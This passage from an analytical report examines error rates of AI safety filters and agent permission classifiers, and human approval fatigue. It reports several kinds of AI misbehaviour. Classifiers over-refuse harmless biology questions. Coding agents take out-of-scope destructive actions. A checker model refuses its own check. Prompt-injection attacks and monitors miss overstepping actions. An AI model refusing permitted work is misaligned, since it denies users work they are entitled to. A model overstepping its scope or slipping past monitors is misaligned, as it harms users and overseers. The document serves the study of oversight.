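|---|---|---|
| Last generation, two separate classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier reading request and reply | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade, no probe | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The developers set the first two systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, but on live traffic one refused nearly twice as much as the other, so a quota set on a reference collection does not determine the intervention rate on other traffic.

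The table also shows that the 87% drop in refusals claimed in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares two different measures. The starting figure, 0.38%, is an increase in refusals across conversations, and the final figure, 0.05%, is the share of queries flagged. The drop is about 32% when the final figure is compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older design.

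### Why a refusal rate is not a false-alarm rate

Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the proportion of queries refused. They measured it in a shadow deployment, running the filter on live traffic without letting it block anything. Anthropic's summary gives the same number as the refusal rate "on harmless queries". This changes the denominator from all queries to harmless ones and counts every refusal as a mistake, although the paper describes no labelling that would show which refusals were mistakes.

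Rearranging the formula for the intervention rate shows what is missing:

false-alarm rate = (intervention rate − base rate × catch rate) ÷ (1 − base rate)

Suppose the filter refuses 0.05% of all queries and catches 90% of harmful ones. Its false-alarm rate then depends on how common harmful queries are. If one query in 100,000 is harmful, the false-alarm rate is 0.049% and only about 2% of refusals are correct. If one in 2,000 is harmful, the false-alarm rate is 0.005% and 90% of refusals are correct.

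The refusal rate is an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, because any filter that does better than chance flags harmless queries no more often than it flags queries overall. An average harmless query therefore has at most a 0.05% chance of refusal. The chance may be higher for a chemist, whose harmless queries look more suspicious than average. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that their probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

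The refusal rate also doesn't measure misses. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, or 0.005 per thousand queries. This figure measures how hard the system is to break. Its denominator includes every query the testers typed while searching for an attack, and an attack counted as high-risk only if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The share of harmful requests the system misses in ordinary use could be quite different.

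### Claude Fable 5: under 5% of sessions

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that sent flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers). Anthropic reported that the filters intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

The 5% figure is an intervention rate per session, so a session with one fallback counts the same as a session with fifty. Anthropic presented it as early data, and none of its posts on the launch, the July return to service or the August retraining describes 5% as a target. Anthropic could have chosen the threshold for other reasons and found out afterwards how often the filters intervened.

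A low average is compatible with a filter that is useless to some people. At launch Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries. If 4% of sessions involved biology and every one of them triggered a fallback, the overall rate would be 4%, while biologists would experience 100%. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collected figures from outside evaluators that show how much the rate depends on the work:

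| Workload | Share that Fable 5 refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use at launch | under 5% of sessions |
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | about 8% of tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | about 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% of questions |

Refusals could have a large effect on measured ability. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures and 93.18% when Opus 4.8 could answer the questions Fable 5 refused.

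*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports a false-alarm rate from one small test. An unnamed tester put 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, and its filter blocked 43 of them (36%). Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fable 5's filter blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none of the 15 on computer security or the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics.

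The 36% depends on the tester's choice of subjects, since half the questions were on biology, chemistry or medicine. The rates for single subjects are more informative, though each is based on only 15 questions. Chance could easily explain the test's headline finding that high-school biology fared worse than virology (Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.10), but it could not easily explain the difference between biology and philosophy.

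### Complaints about hidden filters

Researchers complained about Fable 5's filters, including a hidden safeguard against work on developing frontier language models. At launch, this safeguard could weaken the model's answers without telling the user. *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, by mkotlikov, objected that a figure of "0.03% of traffic" measured only how often the safeguard fired. The essay also argued that users can work around a visible refusal, but if an answer is silently weakened, they may just think the problem is hard. Hidden interventions also make false alarms harder to count, since users cannot report mistakes they don't notice.

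Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. It told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. If Anthropic is right, making a filter visible can itself raise its false-positive rate.

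### The safety margin and the August retraining

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's classifiers deliberately block a safety margin of probably benign requests, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories. The filter is meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as breaking into a system to test its security. Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, mostly help defenders, but the filter still blocks "a large fraction" of them as part of the margin. It also sometimes blocks benign uses, such as debugging, though it is not meant to.

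In the running example, widening the margin means lowering the threshold from 2.326 towards 1.355. Of the three rules, a limit on the miss rate is the closest to this approach, because the margin is meant to reduce missed harmful requests by accepting more false alarms. However, Anthropic has not given a number for such a limit in these posts.

The published figures are partial. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June, after the US government responded to a reported jailbreak with export controls, and restored it on 1 July with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure is the catch rate for only one known attack. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, but Anthropic did not publish how many more. At launch, Anthropic had reported that an outside partner's harmful single-turn cyber requests all failed. That result is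 hard to use without the number of requests, since zero misses in 100 attempts would still be compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules to exempt more benign uses and describe them in detail, then retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's own testing. Questions about lab results or school biology should now usually get through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback.

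The 85% figure is a relative drop in interventions. It does not show the old or new rate, or how much of the drop came from fewer false alarms rather than more misses. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but did not publish a miss rate from before or after the change. Most of the removed fallbacks were probably false alarms, because the drop was large and the launch filter was broad.

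The retraining is also some evidence that Anthropic was not following a quota, because Anthropic used the better classifier to intervene less. Under a quota, it would have kept the number of fallbacks the same and caught more harmful requests with them.

The term "false positive" is ambiguous when a filter has a safety margin. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 has a wider cyber margin because the model is more capable, yet produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch. It defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", so a harmless request that Anthropic blocks on purpose might not count, even though the user would consider it a false alarm.

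Anthropic argued in August that using the broad biology filter, instead of waiting for a better one, had let it release Fable 5 earlier, by weeks or months. Users in other fields got the model sooner, but people with harmless biology questions faced false alarms.

### Auto mode's two error rates

Claude Code originally asked users to approve commands and file changes. In auto mode, which Anthropic built in March 2026, a classifier makes most of these decisions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

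Many actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode always allows tools that only read or search, and it allows edits to files inside the user's project because version control makes them easy to review. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. It doesn't receive tool output either, because an attacker could plant instructions there.

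The classifier is another cascade. The first stage has instructions to err on the side of blocking and answers yes or no in a single token. If it flags an action, the second stage looks at the same material and reasons before deciding. Anthropic measured both kinds of error:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from employees' work | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
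| 52 real actions that overstepped the user's wishes | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but also discards about 11% of the first stage's correct catches on the 52 real cases. The likelihood ratio rises from 11 (93.4 ÷ 8.5) to about 208 (83 ÷ 0.4). If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, precision would rise from about 1% to 17%.

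The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases, 9 of which were misses. Its 95% confidence interval, by Wilson's method, runs from roughly 9% to 30%, while the interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.3% to 0.5%. Anthropic therefore knows much more precisely how often auto mode interrupts harmless work than how often it lets a dangerous action through.

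The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If those are also harder for the classifier to recognise, the true miss rate is higher than the measured one. Anthropic also used this test set to tune the first stage, which tends to make results look better than they would on new cases.

Anthropic does not explain how it established that the 10,000 actions were harmless. If it assumed they were, the 0.4% is an intervention rate rather than a false-alarm rate, though the two would probably be close. For example, if ten of the actions were dangerous and the classifier caught eight of them, 32 of its 40 blocks would be false alarms, and the false-alarm rate would be 0.32%.

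Control passes to a person after three consecutive blocks or twenty in total. False alarms alone should rarely trigger this handover. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless checked actions, on average, to reach twenty. Handovers are therefore more likely in sessions where blocks cluster, either because the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or because the classifier keeps misjudging the same harmless task.

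Anthropic has published newer figures for auto mode. Changes to the classifier cut its miss rate from 12% to 7% on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Anthropic cautions that these are not miss rates on real traffic, because the attacks were designed to find the classifier's weak points. In a separate study of human approvals, auto mode missed 11% of planted dangerous commands.

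Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, and describes this as evidence that auto mode does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks. An intervention rate cannot establish this, because false alarms alone could produce it. If each session had about 26 checked actions, none of them dangerous, and false alarms occurred independently at a rate of 0.4% per action, about 10% of sessions would still include a block.

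### Why a stress test found an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, reports a far higher miss rate. The researchers built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine software operations such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files. A typical request is to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also holds similarly named jobs the agent must leave alone. The researchers counted an action as unsafe if it affected anything outside the permitted set.

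| Actions that changed something | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

Part of the 81% miss rate comes from actions the classifier did not check. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the project file that listed them, and auto mode allows such edits without a check. But leaving out file edits only lowers the miss rate to 70.3%, so most of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% must have another explanation.

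The two miss rates are hard to compare, mainly because the tests contain different kinds of cases. Anthropic's were actions that employees had refused or someone had later flagged. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together and made requests vague, and they warn against comparing their miss rate directly with Anthropic's. A miss rate depends heavily on how hard the harmful items are to recognise. Ji and colleagues' test also used an earlier version of Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. A language model judged the actions, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50.

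The classifier blocked 29.7% of the unsafe actions it checked and 31.9% of the safe ones, which is slightly worse than blocking at random. Cases like these require a better score or better information.

### Missing rules, and figures for other companies' agents

The missing information is largely about what the user permits. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the AmPermBench tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. In the original runs, the three permission checkers missed 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions respectively. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the output of any tool. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying that it may delete only the user's own.

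The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Agent | Misses, original request | Misses, rules stated | Safe actions blocked, original request | Safe actions blocked, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both error rates fell for all three agents, which changing the threshold could not have achieved. But stating every rule in advance may be hard in practice, and the researchers took their rules from the benchmark's answer key.

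These figures can't be used to rank the checkers, because each checker judged only its own agent's actions and the samples were small. Claude Code's agent produced 24 out-of-scope actions, and three runs of its checker on those actions missed 13, 10 and 16. On another benchmark, which plants attacks in ordinary banking and messaging tasks, Claude Code's checker blocked about 12% of authorised actions, Codex's blocked 0.7% and Qwen Code's blocked 13%.

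Replacing the checker with a stronger model did not reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5 as Claude Code's checker, misses fell to 1 in 24, but only because the model refused to perform the second-stage check and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False alarms rose from 23 to 134 on the 224 authorised actions in the banking and messaging tasks.

In another comparison with OpenAI, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with its automatic reviewer on. These rates measure the model and its filter together. Without the reviewer, 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, so turning it on cut successful attacks by about 69%. Without auto mode, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. That left almost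 no attacks for auto mode to stop, so the test provides very little evidence about auto mode's miss rate.

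## What happens to human reviewers when most alarms are false?

When a filter sends a flagged item to a person instead of blocking it, the harm stops only if the person also recognises it. People who get frequent, mostly false alarms may stop checking them properly. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue. People who write about AI agents often call it approval fatigue, because the alarm there is usually a request for permission to run a command.

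### Approving an AI agent's commands

Anthropic published a study of approvals in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment where the agent asked permission before it acted. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

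Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the dangerous command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Chance cannot explain a gap that wide, but the setting might explain some of it. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so some may have approved commands they would refuse on their own computers. Anthropic was also testing its own product. It did not report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier refused in these sessions, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

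The fall from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks, because Anthropic does not report assigning testers at random to see more or fewer requests. Testers who approve everything quickly probably get through more requests, so they may be over-represented among those who had already seen 50. In that case, some of the decline would come from a change in who was being tested rather than from fatigue.

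Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% Anthropic reported when it introduced auto mode. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The high approval rate doesn't show that people are inattentive, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The plan rejections do show that users are willing to push back. But a user may reject a safe plan because they would rather build the thing another way, so the two rejection rates measure different kinds of disagreement.

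Many users act to avoid permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a request, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

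### Independent studies of approval

Other researchers have mostly asked people to describe their own behaviour. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when rushed. The paper warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of trust. A tool that learned a user's preferences from past approvals could grant permissions the user never really considered.

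*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80, the user had let actions run without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not contain enough information for the user to decide. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. Reading the request more carefully would not help much. These reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they cannot show how often approval prevents damage.

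*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment that varied the number of requests people had to review. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions. One group had to approve or refuse all 18 actions. For another group, a model let eight of the legitimate actions through, and participants decided on the other ten, including all seven that overstepped.

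| | Asked about every action | Asked about ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 |
| Share of requests that overstepped | 39% | 70% |
| Overstepping actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% |
| Legitimate actions completed | 94.1% | 96.9% |

People caught slightly less when requests were fewer and more precise, but the difference could be chance, and Yan had not planned this comparison. The 18 requests, which took participants a little over two minutes to deal with, were also probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence about someone who has already approved 200 commands that day.

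The study suggests that people miss some problems for reasons other than fatigue. When asked to approve every action, 88% of participants let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. They seem to have approved extra actions that looked helpful or harmless.

A third group in the experiment set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action before the day began. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the overstepping actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Yan added participants recruited later to this group, so the comparison is not fully randomised. Even so, cutting the average number of requests from 18 to about 11 did not make these participants stricter.

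Whether people review less closely as requests accumulate remains an open question. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers published in November, lists this as a hypothesis for future work. People may also supervise differently as they gain experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. These users may be watching the work closely while barely reading the requests.

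### Hospital alarms and drug warnings

Hospitals have studied the problem for much longer. In a case that drew public attention in 2010, a patient died after a cardiac arrest. The patient's monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the arrest, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

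Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) describe that case in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*. They recorded every alarm in five intensive care units for a month. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of heart-rhythm problem and judged 88.8% of them false. Drew and colleagues call this a false-positive rate, but it is a share of alarms, so in this report's terms it is one minus precision, and precision was about 11%. One patient with unusually weak electrical signals produced 45% of these alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were too.

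Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. There were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal heart rhythm, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device corrected each episode. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds or more, but all 12 were life-threatening. A nurse on such a unit could learn from experience that the episode behind a true alarm usually passes, and wrongly expect a life-threatening one to pass too.

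The hospital responded partly by turning its alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm into silent messages. These alarms had sounded 4,361 times in the month. About 95% were false, and treatment guidelines recommended no treatment even for the true ones. An AI company could similarly stop sending reviewers a type of flag that never leads to action.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) measured responses to alerts using three and a half years of electronic records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders, for things like vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

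Clinicians accepted roughly a fifth of the reminders. Their likelihood of accepting each one fell by 30% for every additional reminder per visit, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders at three per visit would be expected to accept about 14% at four. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

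The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Ancker and colleagues also did not find that people got used to a reminder just with time. Of six newly introduced reminders, only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a drop, probably because some patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which responses to a research-recruitment alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

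Clinicians accepted less than 1% of the drug warnings, so the acceptance rate could hardly fall further. They were probably right to override many of them, since a doctor often has information about the patient that the software lacks. Ancker and colleagues did not judge which overrides were mistakes. Clinicians who received more reminders may also have received worse ones, which would make it reasonable to accept fewer.

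Newer reviews describe a similar pattern and have similar weaknesses. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found 48 studies of alerting, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects and 14 positive ones. In some of the studies, staff deliberately disabled alarms. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes research in British hospitals in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who got fewer than 10. That research relied partly on nurses' own reports from a single point in time, so it cannot show that the alerts caused the difference.

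### The cry-wolf effect

Psychologists have tested more directly whether people ignore alarms because the alarms are usually false. Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984) describes a long series of experiments on how warnings lose credibility after a false alarm, which it calls the false alarm effect. The experiments varied the pacing of warnings, the probability of the threat and the time available to respond. They also tested whether explaining the cause of a false alarm could restore trust.

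Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of their subjects responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. Someone who expected a quarter of the alarms to be real would respond to about a quarter of them. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none. This matching is a poor strategy if the person cannot tell which alarms are real, because the ones they ignore are as likely to be real as the ones they answer. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, found a milder form of the effect, in which people responded more slowly to warnings that were less often true.

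*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) found no evidence that air traffic controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored true alerts or responded to them later, though these centres did have more alerts that nobody acted on. The study analysed 495 real alerts warning that two aircraft were getting too close. Overall, 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres. The same team's conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), reached the same conclusion using 497 alerts from five centres.

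The controllers' alerts were right about 55% of the time, far more often than the heart monitors' alarms. Controllers were also already watching the aircraft on radar, so they could check an alert against what they knew, and they often changed a flight path before the alert sounded. A moderator who opens a flagged conversation for the first time doesn't have that knowledge, and neither does a developer whose agent has been working unattended for an hour. The study compared only five centres, so it could also have missed a modest effect.

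### Missing what rarely appears

People also miss rare things when they search without alarms. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searched artificial baggage images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Experience does not protect against it, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

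Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people distinguished them from other items about as well as when targets were more common, but wanted more evidence before reporting one. Each person behaved like a filter whose threshold had risen, moving along the same ROC curve towards fewer false alarms and more misses. The average shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, but shifts were smaller in larger studies, which may indicate publication bias.

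The shift was stronger when people learned after every search whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Reviewers of AI conversations seldom get feedback this quickly, so laboratory figures may overstate how much the shift affects them. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments with the opposite result, in which people who classified items one at a time without feedback widened a category as it became rarer. Deciding whether a conversation is harmful may be closer to classification than to searching an image, in which case rarity could lead reviewers to accuse more innocent users rather than miss more guilty ones.

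Some kinds of harm are much rarer than harm in general. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs examined millions of searches by players of an airport-security game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who regularly sees attempts to write malware might likewise miss an unfamiliar kind of biological misuse, even if most flags in the queue are correct.

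Some of these misses occur even though the person saw the target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people searching for rare targets often answered "absent" too quickly, although they knew a target was there. Many corrected themselves when the experiment let them change their answer. A short delay before an approval takes effect, with an undo button, might let reviewers correct such slips.

### Three causes and what each rule does about them

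"Alarm fatigue" can refer to three problems: people may receive more alarms than they can handle, distrust alarms that are usually false, or overlook something because it rarely occurs. All three were present in Anthropic's study, where testers faced many requests, nearly all of them harmless, with one dangerous command among them. The study cannot show which problem had the largest effect.

When reviewers see only flagged conversations, the filter's precision is also the share of their queue that is harmful, so distrust of the filter and rarity of harm tend to occur together. They lead to different mistakes. A reviewer who distrusts the filter may not open a flagged conversation, while one who is used to finding nothing may read it and wrongly conclude that it is fine. For reviewers who check random unflagged conversations, harm is also rare, but there is no alarm to distrust.

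| Cause | Intervention quota | False-alarm limit |
|---|---|---|
| Too many alarms | Relieves it directly by capping all flags | Caps only the false ones |
| Low precision | No guarantee; the filter must fill its quota even if nothing is harmful | Relieves it if the limit is strict compared with the base rate |
| Rare targets | Does not make harm less rare | Does not make harm less rare |

A quota set as a share of traffic limits reviewers' workload only while traffic is stable. If the service in the running example grew from 1,000,000 to 2,000,000 requests a day, reviewers would receive 20,000 flags a day under a 1% quota instead of 10,000. To protect reviewers' attention, the quota has to be set as a number of items per reviewer.

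Raising precision by tightening a false-alarm limit can cause the filter to miss many more harmful requests. For half the flags in the running example to be correct, the limit would have to be about 0.001%, which puts the threshold at 4.25. The filter would then flag about 11 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones a day, and miss the other 89 harmful ones. A quota of 22 flags a day would currently give the same result. But if the harmful requests stopped, the quota would still produce 22 flags a day, all of them false, while the false-alarm limit would produce about 11.

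The filter makes harm more common in the review queue, though neither rule changes how rare it is in the traffic. At a 1% false-alarm rate, one in 134 requests in the queue is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 in the traffic. That is still below the 1% prevalence at which Wolfe's searchers missed 30% of targets. A better score would increase the proportion of harmful requests in the queue further.

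Managers can also plant known harmful items in the queue. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested this with people looking for a letter T among Ls. People missed fewer targets when the task included planted ones and they were told afterwards whether they had found them. But the benefit for each kind of target depended on how often that kind was planted, so planting malware requests might do little to help reviewers detect other misuse.

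Earlier attempts to help people find rare targets had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only short periods of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not catch more cancers than having two people read each scan.

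### The catch rate of filter and reviewer together

If a person has to confirm every flag before anything happens, that person acts as the second stage of a cascade, so the two catch rates multiply:

combined catch rate = filter's catch rate × reviewer's catch rate on the harmful items it flags

In Anthropic's study, auto mode blocked 937 dangerous commands, 800 of which the testers approved. The testers blocked 143, 6 of which auto mode allowed. Both therefore blocked the same 137 commands.

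| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Suppose auto mode had only flagged commands and left the decision to people who behaved like these testers. The filter's catch rate is 937 ÷ 1,053, or 89.0%. The testers' catch rate on the commands it flagged is 137 ÷ 937, or 14.6%. Multiplying the two gives a combined catch rate of 13.0%, slightly worse than the 13.6% the testers managed without a filter.

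This calculation should use the testers' catch rate on the commands that auto mode caught, which was higher than their overall rate of 13.6%. On the 116 commands that auto mode missed, they blocked only 6 (5.2%). Multiplying auto mode's catch rate of 89.0% by the testers' overall rate gives 12.1%, which is too low. Filters and people often find the same cases easy, so a person adds less as a backup than their overall catch rate suggests. If either the filter or the tester could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%), hardly more than auto mode alone.

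Real reviewers of flagged commands would probably do better than 14.6%, because the testers saw the dangerous command among routine ones, most of which a filter would have removed first. Yan's experiment gives a more hopeful figure. The model sent all seven overstepping actions to the participants, so the combined catch rate was the share they blocked, 53.9%.

The product also explains how a more sensitive filter can make people less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical guards for a coding agent, one that asks for approval five times and another that asks hundreds of times. The second is more likely to flag the malicious action, but by then the person is approving every request.

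In the running example, a threshold of 2.326 sends reviewers about 10,000 requests a day, 75 of them harmful. If they recognise 60% of those, they stop 45. Lowering the threshold to 2 adds 9 harmful requests to the queue but more than doubles its length, to about 22,800. If the longer queue reduces the reviewers' catch rate from 60% to below about 53.5%, they will stop fewer than 45 harmful requests, even though the company is paying for more review.

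The loss could be much larger if reviewers behaved like the subjects Bliss and colleagues tested. Suppose they act on a share of flags equal to the filter's precision and choose those flags at random.

| Threshold | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Share acted on | Harmful stopped per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.326 | 75 | 9,999 | 0.74% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 50 | 1,350 | 3.6% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 33% | 5.3 |

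Under this assumption, the strictest filter flags about a fifth as many harmful requests as the most lenient one, yet reviewers stop about nine times as many. Real reviewers can read a request before deciding, so they should do much better than this at every threshold. A company can measure how much better by planting known harmful requests in the queue at different flag volumes and counting how many its reviewers stop.

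## What does an audit budget fix?

An audit budget fixes how many items people examine, but not how many of those items are harmful or how many harmful ones go unexamined. To set a threshold from it, a developer converts reviewers' time into a number of items, then into a share of traffic.

### From reviewer hours to a share of traffic

The conversion is simple arithmetic:

permitted share = reviewers × hours per reviewer × items per hour ÷ total items

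Suppose the service in the running example employs 20 reviewers, each of whom can read closely for five hours a day. At six minutes per request, the team can review 1,000 requests a day, or 0.1% of traffic. A threshold of about 3.104 sends them that many, including 46 of the day's 100 harmful requests and 954 harmless ones.

This assumes that every review takes equally long. A harmful request might take 20 minutes, because the reviewer has to read the account's history and decide whether to ban it. The ordinary queue would then take about 111 hours instead of 100. If a jailbreak raised the number of harmful requests to 20,000 a day, nearly all of the top 1,000 would be harmful, and reviewing them would take about 333 hours. A developer who needs to cap hours therefore has to budget reviewers' minutes instead of the number of items.

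Some real workloads are much smaller. The trade publication SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own coding agents' sessions over five months and escalated about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts to its safety and security teams. That is at most about one session in 10,000, and many of the alerts came from deliberate tests by staff. If each alert took an hour to investigate, one or two people could have handled them all. However, the figure is a count of the alerts escalated, not necessarily a limit OpenAI had set.

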